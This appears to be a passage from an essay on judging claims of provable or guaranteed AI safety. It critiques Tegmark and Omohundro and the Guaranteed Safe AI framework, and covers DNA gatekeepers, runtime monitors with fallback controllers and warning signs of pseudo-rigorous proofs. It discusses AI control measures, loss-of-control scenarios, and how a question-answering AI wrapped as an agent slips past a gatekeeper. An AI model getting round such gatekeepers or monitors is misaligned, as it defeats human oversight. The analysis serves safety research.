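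Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, describe mathematical proof as humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AGI. Their plan has three steps:

1. AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI systems turn these into ordinary software that carries a proof that it meets a specification.
3. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run any software without one.

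People would write the specification with help from AI. They would need to understand the specification and the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long, but not the software or its proof.

Most of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is a research plan, and they present it as one. They expect it to become feasible "soon", admit that some components "don't yet exist" and end with a list of open problems. But elsewhere they write as if the missing parts already existed. They claim that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems", although nobody has a precise formal model of a society, and one of their own open problems is to work out how far a real device can depart from its formal model.

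Some of the vocabulary also needs checking. Tegmark and Omohundro define a "provably compliant system" as any system that provably meets "certain formal specifications". Every system meets a specification that requires nothing, so the term means nothing until somebody names the specification. They also use "prove" in a different sense when they compare their plan to drug regulation, where a company must "prove" to experts that a new drug is safe. Drug companies do this with clinical trials, which are tests, and Tegmark and Omohundro consider tests insufficient for AGI.

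The paper's full title calls the plan "the only path to controllable AGI". One argument for this uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every structure that satisfies some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro add that computers have a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

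If nothing outside a program can influence it, one could in principle list every state it can reach, and the list would either contain a violation or prove the program safe. But one kilobyte of memory already has about 10^2466 possible states, so a system may well be safe even though nobody has found a proof, or ever could. The lack of a proof is even weaker evidence that a system could harm people. If the axioms leave out facts about human beings, the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms permit harm, and the omitted facts might rule it out.

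Omohundro has since claimed, more modestly, that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. The hundreds of bugs Claude found in heavily fuzzed libraries support this claim for software security. Gödel's theorem doesn't support it, because the theorem can't show how likely a system is to be unsafe.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put several research programmes into one framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the seventeen authors. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts:

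- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification, as long as the world behaves like the model.

The framework doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system works, as long as the verifier has to approve every output.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. These are examples from near the two ends of each scale:

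| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models that follow provably from the laws of physics |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | A formal statement of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof that the chance of failure is below a stated limit |

A reviewer should ask for the grade of each part, because the word "guaranteed" covers a wide range. The definition even allows an estimate that approaches a correct upper limit on the risk as a computer runs for longer, but could be far too low at any given moment. Nora Ammann, who helped write the definition, concedes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that people can't trust a particular estimate of this kind.

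The framework also makes it possible to include doubts about the model. Suppose that at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. If a system is provably safe in the model for n steps, it is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With one step per second and ε equal to one in a million, this limit falls to about 37% in less than twelve days. The formula is useful, but someone has to determine the value of ε.

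### A guarantee about dangerous DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Both papers discuss preventing AI from helping someone make dangerous DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro write that an AI for biochemical design "would not synthesize designs unless they were provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent that verifies whether a sequence's "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound".

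Neither paper states the theorem. In the form used for earlier announcements, it would be roughly this:

*For every sequence that the system approves, if the world behaves as the model describes, the probability that somebody uses the sequence to cause harm is below p.*

The first thing to check is the specification. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the agent should reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxic substances, and accept those with potential benefits for health. The second requirement is useful because without it, an agent that rejected everything would pass. But the two requirements conflict. Botulinum toxin is both a deadly poison and a common medicine, so a literal reading of the specification would require the agent to both reject and accept its gene, which no system can do.

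Dalrymple and colleagues give "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology" as their world model, but this names a research field rather than a model. They acknowledge in a footnote that even perfect physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Harm also depends on what people do with a sequence, which this world model doesn't include.

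The proposal does not specify p, the limit on the probability of harmful use, and even a small value might not be enough. If p were one in a million for each sequence and the system approved a million sequences a year, the theorem would still allow about one harmful use a year. The makers would have to say whether the limit applies to each sequence or to all of them together.

"Safe for humans" has no definition either. A peanut protein is harmless to most people but can kill a few, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether its sequence counts as safe.

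The theorem therefore has no usable specification, model or number. Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their example is one of eight sketches, some of which they describe as too ambitious for anyone to have built yet. Tegmark and Omohundro are less careful in this passage, since they say a list of such safeguards could stop a terrorist attack "at every stage".

### A smaller theorem that people could prove

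Omohundro later replied that he and Tegmark had never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of allowed sequences, and a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the synthesis machine would block everything else. The passage in the paper doesn't mention a list, so critics had good reason to read it as they did. But the list leads to a much better theorem:

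*For every order, the machine makes the sequence only if it is on the approved list.*

The gatekeeper could keep the list sorted and use binary search. Proving the software correct would be a modest project by the standards of 2026. Proving the hardware secure would be harder, because someone might open the machine and bypass the gatekeeper. Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection among their open problems.

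Under the smaller theorem, the board still has to judge the biology, so the public claim should be that the machine makes only what the board has approved, not that its products have been proved harmless. The theorem also covers only a small fraction of possible sequences, since there are about 10^60 that are 100 letters long. Scientists who want a new one have to wait for approval.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest another small guarantee, for machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". This would slow research less, because new sequences would normally pass. But the makers would need an exact definition of each pathogen, and the guarantee would not cover dangers missing from the list.

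### Can anyone model the physical world?

The most detailed criticism of the larger theorem is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson points out that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has complete formal rules for physics, chemistry and biology. Even with complete rules, a proof about a person would also need data about that person's body.

Dickson thinks predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would take a simulation of a whole body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A project at Google that mapped a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping the whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes.

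Dickson also discusses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to 40%, which is a worthwhile improvement but far from a guarantee of landing safely.

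Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the DNA proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Ammann replies that a world model can be a *sound overapproximation* instead of an exact description. Such a model allows everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. Suppose a room is below 30°C and its heater can raise the temperature by at most 2 degrees a minute. After ten minutes, the room must be below 50°C, even if nobody knows the exact starting temperature or what the heater did.

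This answers Dickson's demand for complete data, but such limits loosen over time. After an hour, the same reasoning shows only that the room is below 150°C. A conservative model is useful if it still rules out the harm when somebody needs the guarantee.

An obvious conservative model of an unfamiliar DNA sequence is that it might be harmful. A gatekeeper that used this model would block every new sequence, which leads back to the approved list. Conservative models of people have the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and checking that the system is safe for all of them. But if the set includes everything a person could do, a household robot that hands someone a kitchen knife would fail the check. A commenter on Ammann's post rightly asked how anyone would make a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

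Some sound approximations with real content are feasible. The heater is a simple example, and the rule for following distances between cars is a more serious one, so another commenter on the post went too far in calling this claim "risible". But neither example shows that anyone can build such approximations for biology or psychology.

Omohundro responds to the complexity of the world by arguing that engineers can choose designs they can analyse. Chip makers, for example, follow design rules that keep the behaviour of their circuits predictable. This is a good reply for machines, and the right reply to arguments from Rice's theorem. It doesn't help with the human body, because nobody designed it to be easy to verify.

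Dalrymple and colleagues also note that many of the most worrying loss-of-control scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans. They think it reasonable to assume that if AI can become that powerful, people can build sufficiently accurate world models. This assumption is doubtful because an attacker only needs to know enough to make one plan work, while a guarantee has to cover every plan.

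### Watching for mistakes in the model

Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, wants to monitor systems after deployment and switch to a simpler backup system if the world stops behaving as the model predicts. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the theorem holds only under its assumptions and a monitor can detect when one of them fails. The commenter who used the word "risible" missed this, and thought that monitoring, though a good idea, would be pointless if people really had a guarantee.

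Monitoring can also make the theorem easier to prove. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller operates the system as long as a simple backup controller could still return it to safety. The verifier then has to check only a couple of steps ahead, rather than prove that the advanced controller will always behave well.

Monitoring a system and switching to a backup works best if people can notice trouble early and undo it. For example, a monitor could switch off a heater at 45°C. But if somebody released a dangerous virus because a model had wrongly called its sequence harmless, switching to a backup would not undo the release.

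### When proofs become cheap

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted that AI would soon make proofs about software much faster and cheaper. Examples include the no-crash proofs that Smith reported and Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal's encryption code. Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with theorem proving, but he argued that modelling and specification were the harder problems and that AI might not solve them in time. The progress so far doesn't refute him, because the DeepMind proofs still rest on specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust.

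Hatfield-Dodds has three objections that would remain even if proofs cost nothing:

- Neural networks are too large for existing tools to analyse, even at a few billion parameters, and treating floating-point numbers as exact makes the results irrelevant.
- A proof about a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model is accurate. He would rather list the possible threats and examine them directly.
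- Building verified tools is useful, but it doesn't replace work on AI safety.

The defenders can largely avoid the objection about size. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use large neural networks to find algorithms, and then run verified software instead, so the networks themselves wouldn't need to be verified. They think the software would be just as fast. But they haven't shown that people can convert everything a large network does into such software, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit programs will match machine learning at what it does best. A gatekeeper is more promising because the network can stay as it is. The gatekeeper works like the fixed program that limits an infusion pump to 5 ml an hour regardless of the controller's output.

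Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the complaint about world models by saying that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least requires writing them down. Regulators can then challenge them. This is an advantage if the assumptions are specific enough to test, like "the heater adds at most 2 degrees a minute" rather than "the model includes all relevant effects."

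Hatfield-Dodds illustrates his objection about tools with an AI that only answers questions. Once somebody releases it, anyone can turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly query it for the next action and carry out that action. A gatekeeper doesn't prevent this unless every dangerous action has to pass through one.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, which is why they want a worldwide rule that powerful hardware must block any software that lacks a safety proof. The rule would be one of the guarantee's assumptions, and it depends on politics as much as on mathematics. Omohundro has since acknowledged that even small models running on phones may become able to cause harm, in which case the rule would have to cover phones too.

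### What people are proving in 2026

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared. ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024) argued for mathematical assurance and reported that fewer than 0.4% of papers at leading AI conferences contained keywords about proof or similar methods.

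ARIA also criticised benchmarks, but overstated the case by writing that their statistical assumptions are sound only for infinitely large sets of tests. About 4,600 randomly chosen tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The more serious problem is that real use may differ from the tests, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't fix that.

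By 2026 part of the programme had a more limited goal. ARIA invited teams to use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs, on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one project it funds, Keystone, whose researchers want to verify the software that runs large language models for many customers at once. A fault in this software could make the service unavailable or leak data between customers who share a processor.

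A proof that Keystone's software isolates customers from one another would be valuable, but it would cover only the software around the model. If a customer asked for help with a dangerous virus and the model provided it, the software could still meet its specification by delivering the answer to the right customer.

Other projects also concern the infrastructure around AI models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centres with one-way data links and formally verified protocols, which would make it harder for foreign governments to steal AI models. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) introduces a report on whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure that AI runs on.

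Some projects use AI only to help with the proof, and the theorem isn't about an AI system. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, software in the Linux kernel that encrypts network connections. The team promises either a machine-checked proof or a detailed account of where the tools, methods or AI fell short. This is a good way to announce a project because readers know in advance what would count as failure. The Signal proofs, which leave out key generation among other things, are also about ordinary software, and they don't show that the AI agents that wrote them are safe.

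These four kinds of claim are easy to confuse:

| Subject of the proof | Example | What the proof would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary software | Signal's encryption code | Anything about AI systems |
| Software around an AI system | Keystone | Whether the model's answers are harmful |
| A gate that the AI's outputs must pass | A DNA machine with an approved list | Whether the list is right, and what bypasses the gate |
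| The AI's effects on the world | No approved sequence harms anyone | Whether the world model is accurate |

People have published proofs of the kind in the top row and are working on the kind below it. The approved list would be a realistic next step. Neither position paper contains a proof of the last kind for any AI system.

### Plans and present claims

Dalrymple and colleagues deserve a favourable verdict because a research programme isn't pseudo-rigorous if its proponents say which parts are missing, even if it never succeeds. They say that accurate world models, precise specifications and verification at scale "are all difficult problems", recommend combining their approach with others, and expect partial successes to be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise lists guaranteed safety by design as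 a subject for research and notes that the world models "remain challenging to construct".

Tegmark and Omohundro made a good prediction that proofs would become easier to produce, and they list open problems honestly. But they overclaim when they write that social systems can be modelled precisely, and their argument from Gödel's theorem doesn't establish that proof is the only path to controllable AGI.

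One document can contain both kinds of statement. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth among the field's priorities and says that it "cannot eliminate all risks". But the same passage begins with a promise of guarantees that AI systems and their infrastructure "behave exactly as intended", when a proof can only show that they behave as specified.

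The critics sometimes overstate their case too. Dickson writes that most advocates expect proofs of a zero failure rate for AI systems in the physical world. That may describe parts of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, but Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly include limits on the probability of harm. Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification, wants it used alongside other methods, and objects only to overclaiming.

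If a company advertises a "guaranteed safe" biology assistant and cites Dalrymple and colleagues, a reviewer should ask for the world model, the specification and the value of p. The paper explains why a company needs all three but doesn't supply them. If the company can't supply them either, its claim is pseudo-rigorous, even if the research it cites is respectable.

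## How much each warning sign should count

A company that relies on a single guarantee can run every check described so far, but a reviewer with fifty claims to assess has to choose which ones deserve several days of work. Warning signs help with that choice, though only the checks can settle whether a claim holds. An undefined term, for example, makes a claim suspicious, while an input that meets all the theorem's conditions and still makes the system fail refutes the guarantee, even if the claim had no warning signs.

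### The likelihood ratio

The strength of a warning sign depends on how much more often it appears in unsound claims than in sound ones, a ratio statisticians call the *likelihood ratio*. If a sign is equally common in both, the ratio is 1 and the reviewer learns nothing from it, however bad it looks.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that only one claim in ten is sound, so the odds of soundness are 1 to 9, and that a certain sign appears in 60% of unsound claims and 10% of sound ones. The ratio is 6. Among 1,000 claims, the numbers are as follows:

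| | Sound | Unsound | Odds of soundness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | 100 | 900 | 1 to 9 |
| With the sign | 10 | 540 | 1 to 54 |
| Without the sign | 90 | 360 | 1 to 4 |

A claim with the warning sign has less than a 2% chance of being sound. But a reviewer who discards every such claim loses ten sound ones, and most of the remaining claims are still unsound.

The starting odds matter too. If nine claims in ten were sound to begin with, the same sign would leave odds of 3 to 2 in the claim's favour. A claim that uses a coined term is therefore less likely to be sound if it arrives in an unsolicited email than if it appears in a paper from a team with a good record.

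Two independent signs, each with a ratio of 6, would together have a ratio of 36. But signs often have a common cause. A company that keeps its method secret will probably leave both constants unexplained and terms undefined, so the second sign adds little to the first.

Nobody seems to have measured these ratios for safety claims, and a few famous cases aren't enough to estimate them. The NIST curve seeds were harmless despite looking suspicious, and OCB2's proof was wrong even though it looked fine. A reviewer can at least ask how often honest people show the same warning sign. They often coin terms, for example, but rarely refuse to define them.

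### Readers who liked a meaningless equation

Many readers treat mathematics as a sign of quality. The experiment with an irrelevant equation, mentioned earlier, shows how strong this effect is and whom it affects. For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults online. They read two abstracts, one about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers.

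Each person saw one of the abstracts, chosen at random, with an extra sentence at the end. It announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation, which Eriksson had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. People rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100, and Eriksson subtracted the rating of the unaltered abstract from that of the altered one:

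| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The effect is modest, since individual differences varied by about 21 points around the average. Chance could easily explain the results for medicine and for mathematics, science and technology, but not for the other two.

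Experience reading research reports didn't weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 as among those who had read between 10 and 100. So a company shouldn't ask its managers or lawyers whether a safety proof looks serious, even if they read technical reports every week.

The people with technical degrees did better, but on average even they hardly marked an abstract down for containing a meaningless sentence. A reviewer should therefore have mathematical training and an explicit instruction to say what each symbol stands for.

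Eriksson didn't test whether mathematical training caused the difference. His participants also earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and 88% had a master's degree rather than a doctorate, so professional reviewers may be harder to impress.

### Ten signs that a breakthrough is wrong

In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, asked how to decide within ten minutes whether a supposed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. These are his signs, in shortened form:

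1. The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting software for mathematics.
2. They don't understand the question.
3. Their approach seems to prove something much stronger, perhaps even something false.
4. It conflicts with a known impossibility result that they never mention.
5. The abstract says "we show", but the conclusion says "seems to work".
6. The paper goes straight into technicalities without a new idea.
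7. It doesn't build on earlier work.
8. It spends a lot of space on standard material.
9. It dwells on practical consequences or deep philosophical implications.
10. The techniques seem too weak for the problem.

In the comments, he added that such papers often don't discuss the barriers that stopped earlier attempts or don't clearly separate a claim from its proof.

Aaronson wrote that the TeX test catches at least 60% of incorrect breakthrough claims. He didn't give the percentage of correct claims that also fail it, so we can't calculate how strongly a failure suggests that a claim is wrong, but he named two pioneers of quantum computing, David Deutsch and Lov Grover, who don't use TeX. He also warned that a paper can fail several tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong. A commenter objected that a celebrated paper on testing whether numbers are prime fails three of them. Aaronson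 disagreed because he had seen a big new idea in it. A reader has to know the field to apply those three tests.

Signs 3 and 4 can be enough to show that an argument is invalid. His example for sign 3 is about 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. According to another commenter, failed proofs that 3SAT is hard typically rely on the claim that there are exponentially many possible choices and that ruling out each one takes time. The same is true of 2SAT, which has two variables per condition, but a fast method for 2SAT exists. The argument must therefore be invalid, and the reviewer doesn't need to find the faulty line.

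The same test works on safety arguments. If a proof that an infusion pump is safe never uses the fact that its valve can close, it would also prove that a pump whose valve is jammed open is safe.

### The JVG algorithm

In March 2026 people asked Aaronson about the "JVG algorithm", which its creators had named after themselves. Popular articles said it would let a quantum computer with only 5,000 physical qubits break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. Breaking RSA-2048 requires factoring a 2,048-bit number.

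Shor's algorithm, the standard quantum method for factoring a number N, calculates the remainder of x^r after division by N for a huge number of values of r at once. As Aaronson explains in *The "JVG algorithm" is crap*, JVG instead calculates these remainders beforehand on an ordinary computer and loads them into the quantum one. The method needs about N² values of r. That is only 225 for N = 15, but more than 10^1,200 for a 2,048-bit number, so the preparation would never finish.

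Aaronson suggested new signs for his list. The paper had appeared on Preprints.org instead of a site that researchers in the field normally use, and clickbait sites had spread the story while reputable science news ignored it. Commenters added that the researchers had named the method after themselves and had fitted curves to results for tiny numbers. All of these signs can mislead. For example, one commenter pointed out that French academics have to post their work on a site other than the usual one, so a real breakthrough may well appear there.

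Preparing a table in advance isn't suspicious by itself either. Craig Gidney described a working technique called windowing, in which one lookup in a table of 2^w numbers replaces w separate steps. For a register of 2,048 qubits and w = 4, his formulas give about 2,100 operations instead of 16,400. With w = 2,048, the table would be impossibly large. JVG fails because its table is too large, which anyone who knows Shor's algorithm can work out in minutes.

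### Signs that AI has made less useful

AI models write fluent prose and typeset it correctly, so good presentation no longer shows that an author knows the subject. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints. Those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

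The study is limited because it detected AI use from abstracts alone, used publication as a rough measure of quality, and had data only up to June 2024, when models were much weaker. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that many long-standing trends in scientific writing and collaboration continued unchanged after 2022. But overall trends can continue even as polished writing becomes useless for judging an individual paper.

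Poor presentation has become less informative too. The results that OpenAI released in October 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says roughly that certain optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She also complained that it includes irrelevant citations and relies on earlier work without explaining how it gets around known impossibility results. These faults resemble several of the ten signs, yet Aaronson notes that the proof has a Lean certificate.

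The 372 results that OpenAI published were unpleasant to read but had few known errors. Four days after publication, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones. Hardly anyone had read the papers by then, so more errors may have been found since. Lance Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that early versions of important human proofs were often badly written too.

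A valid proof also counts for less than it used to, because it no longer shows that somebody thought the theorem important, as Keles pointed out. The warning signs that have stayed most reliable concern content, such as a missing number or a definition that excludes nothing. An AI model can easily supply a definition, but the reviewer can then test it.

### Testing whether authors understand their work

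Some institutions now test the author's understanding directly. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reason: AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why they matter. For its 2027 conference, STOC introduced these rules as an experiment:

- All authors must be human and give their names, and nobody may appear on more than five submissions.
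- Submissions are public.
- An author, visible on screen, must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how.
- The committee may reject a paper without full review if its main ideas are too hard to find, according to STOC's call for papers.

Submissions rose despite the limit. STOC's public list shows 1,665, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had expected. There might have been more without the rules.

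Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) supports much of this but raises several objections. Judging papers by their videos could hurt non-native English speakers and worsen unconscious bias. The limit may hurt students whose adviser publishes a lot, and some authors may hold papers back to avoid making preliminary results public. Naming the authors also makes it easier to judge papers by status, which Kusumegi and colleagues expect more reviewers to do as good writing stops being informative.

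The videos also take time. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on one for an earlier conference, though she enjoys making polished ones and STOC now accepts a plain recording of a video call. If each video lasts 25 minutes, watching all of them once would take almost 700 hours.

The rule about bad talks is harder to defend. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call the video supplementary and say that reviewers don't have to watch it, but also let them reject a paper solely because of a poor talk, "with no consideration of the technical merits". That may suit a conference that wants good speakers, but it would be the wrong rule for judging whether a guarantee is sound, because a paper with an important and correct theorem could be rejected.

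FOCS, another leading theory conference, hasn't decided what to do. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers about videos, submission limits and anonymous review, with answers due by 4 January 2027.

University departments face the same problem when they hire. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) expects people to word their AI disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees judge them by those disclosures. He reports a proposal from a group of theorists that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test understanding more thoroughly, for example with a blackboard talk.

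Someone can understand a scheme well and still be wrong about its security. The designer of OCB2 could presumably have given an excellent talk about it, even though its security proof was flawed. Fortnow describes the opposite case. As a student, he had checked every step of a proof, but when his adviser asked for the intuition, he had none.

A safety reviewer should still ask the makers for such a talk. Someone who can't explain the theorem probably can't tell customers which conditions to meet. Half an hour of questions, such as "What would break this?", is more useful than a prepared video because the makers can't script the answers.

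### Cheap checks first

The checks differ greatly in cost, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones:

| Time | Checks | Faults they could have exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes | State the theorem in one sentence and compare it with the public claim. Name a bad system that it excludes. | VIPER's proof covered only the first level. InstaHide had no definition of privacy. |
| Hours | Trace the constants. Replace coined terms with their definitions. List the axioms, the premises and any admitted lemmas. | The libcrux specification had a wrong rounding constant. AIX's theorems assumed the hard part. |
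| Days | Attack the specification. Rerun the proof with current, independent checkers. Test the deployed system and read its unproved code. | The Wi-Fi proof allowed key reinstallation. The training code with ε = 0.21 added too little noise. |

These times are rough, and systems as complex as seL4 or WPA2 need far longer. But rerunning a proof can be much quicker than reading it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Other people had confirmed it by the next day, too soon for anyone to have read it all.

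A quick check can be worthwhile even if it rarely settles a claim. Suppose a full audit takes 24 working hours. If a ten-minute check settles one claim in twenty, it avoids an average of 72 minutes of auditing per claim, a net saving of 62 minutes. But passing the quick checks is only weak evidence of soundness, because many unsound claims pass them too.

### When to stop

A reviewer can stop as soon as a decisive check fails. The verdict should name the public claim that failed and any narrower claim that still holds, such as "correct for arrays of at most 2^30 elements". The reviewer can also stop if the makers can't supply a statement or definition when asked, and record that nobody has established the claim.

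Warning signs alone justify setting a claim aside, but the accurate verdict is then "not reviewed". Aaronson did this with the paper that prompted his list. He said it hadn't met his threshold for reading, and that he would welcome an opinion from anyone who had read it.

Knowing when to stop checking is harder if a claim keeps passing. One way to decide is to compare the cost of the next check with the loss it might prevent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another day of review costs $2,000 and a failure would cost $10 million. The day is worth paying for if it has more than a one in 5,000 chance of preventing that failure. If a failure would cost only $20,000, the chance would have to be more than one in ten. When a failure could kill people, the reviewer will usually run out of useful checks before reaching one that isn't worth its cost.

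Sometimes no further check of the proof could change the decision. Suppose a separate, fixed program already limits an infusion pump to a safe rate, and the hospital would use the pump on that basis alone. The reviewer should then spend the remaining time checking that program instead of the controller's proof.
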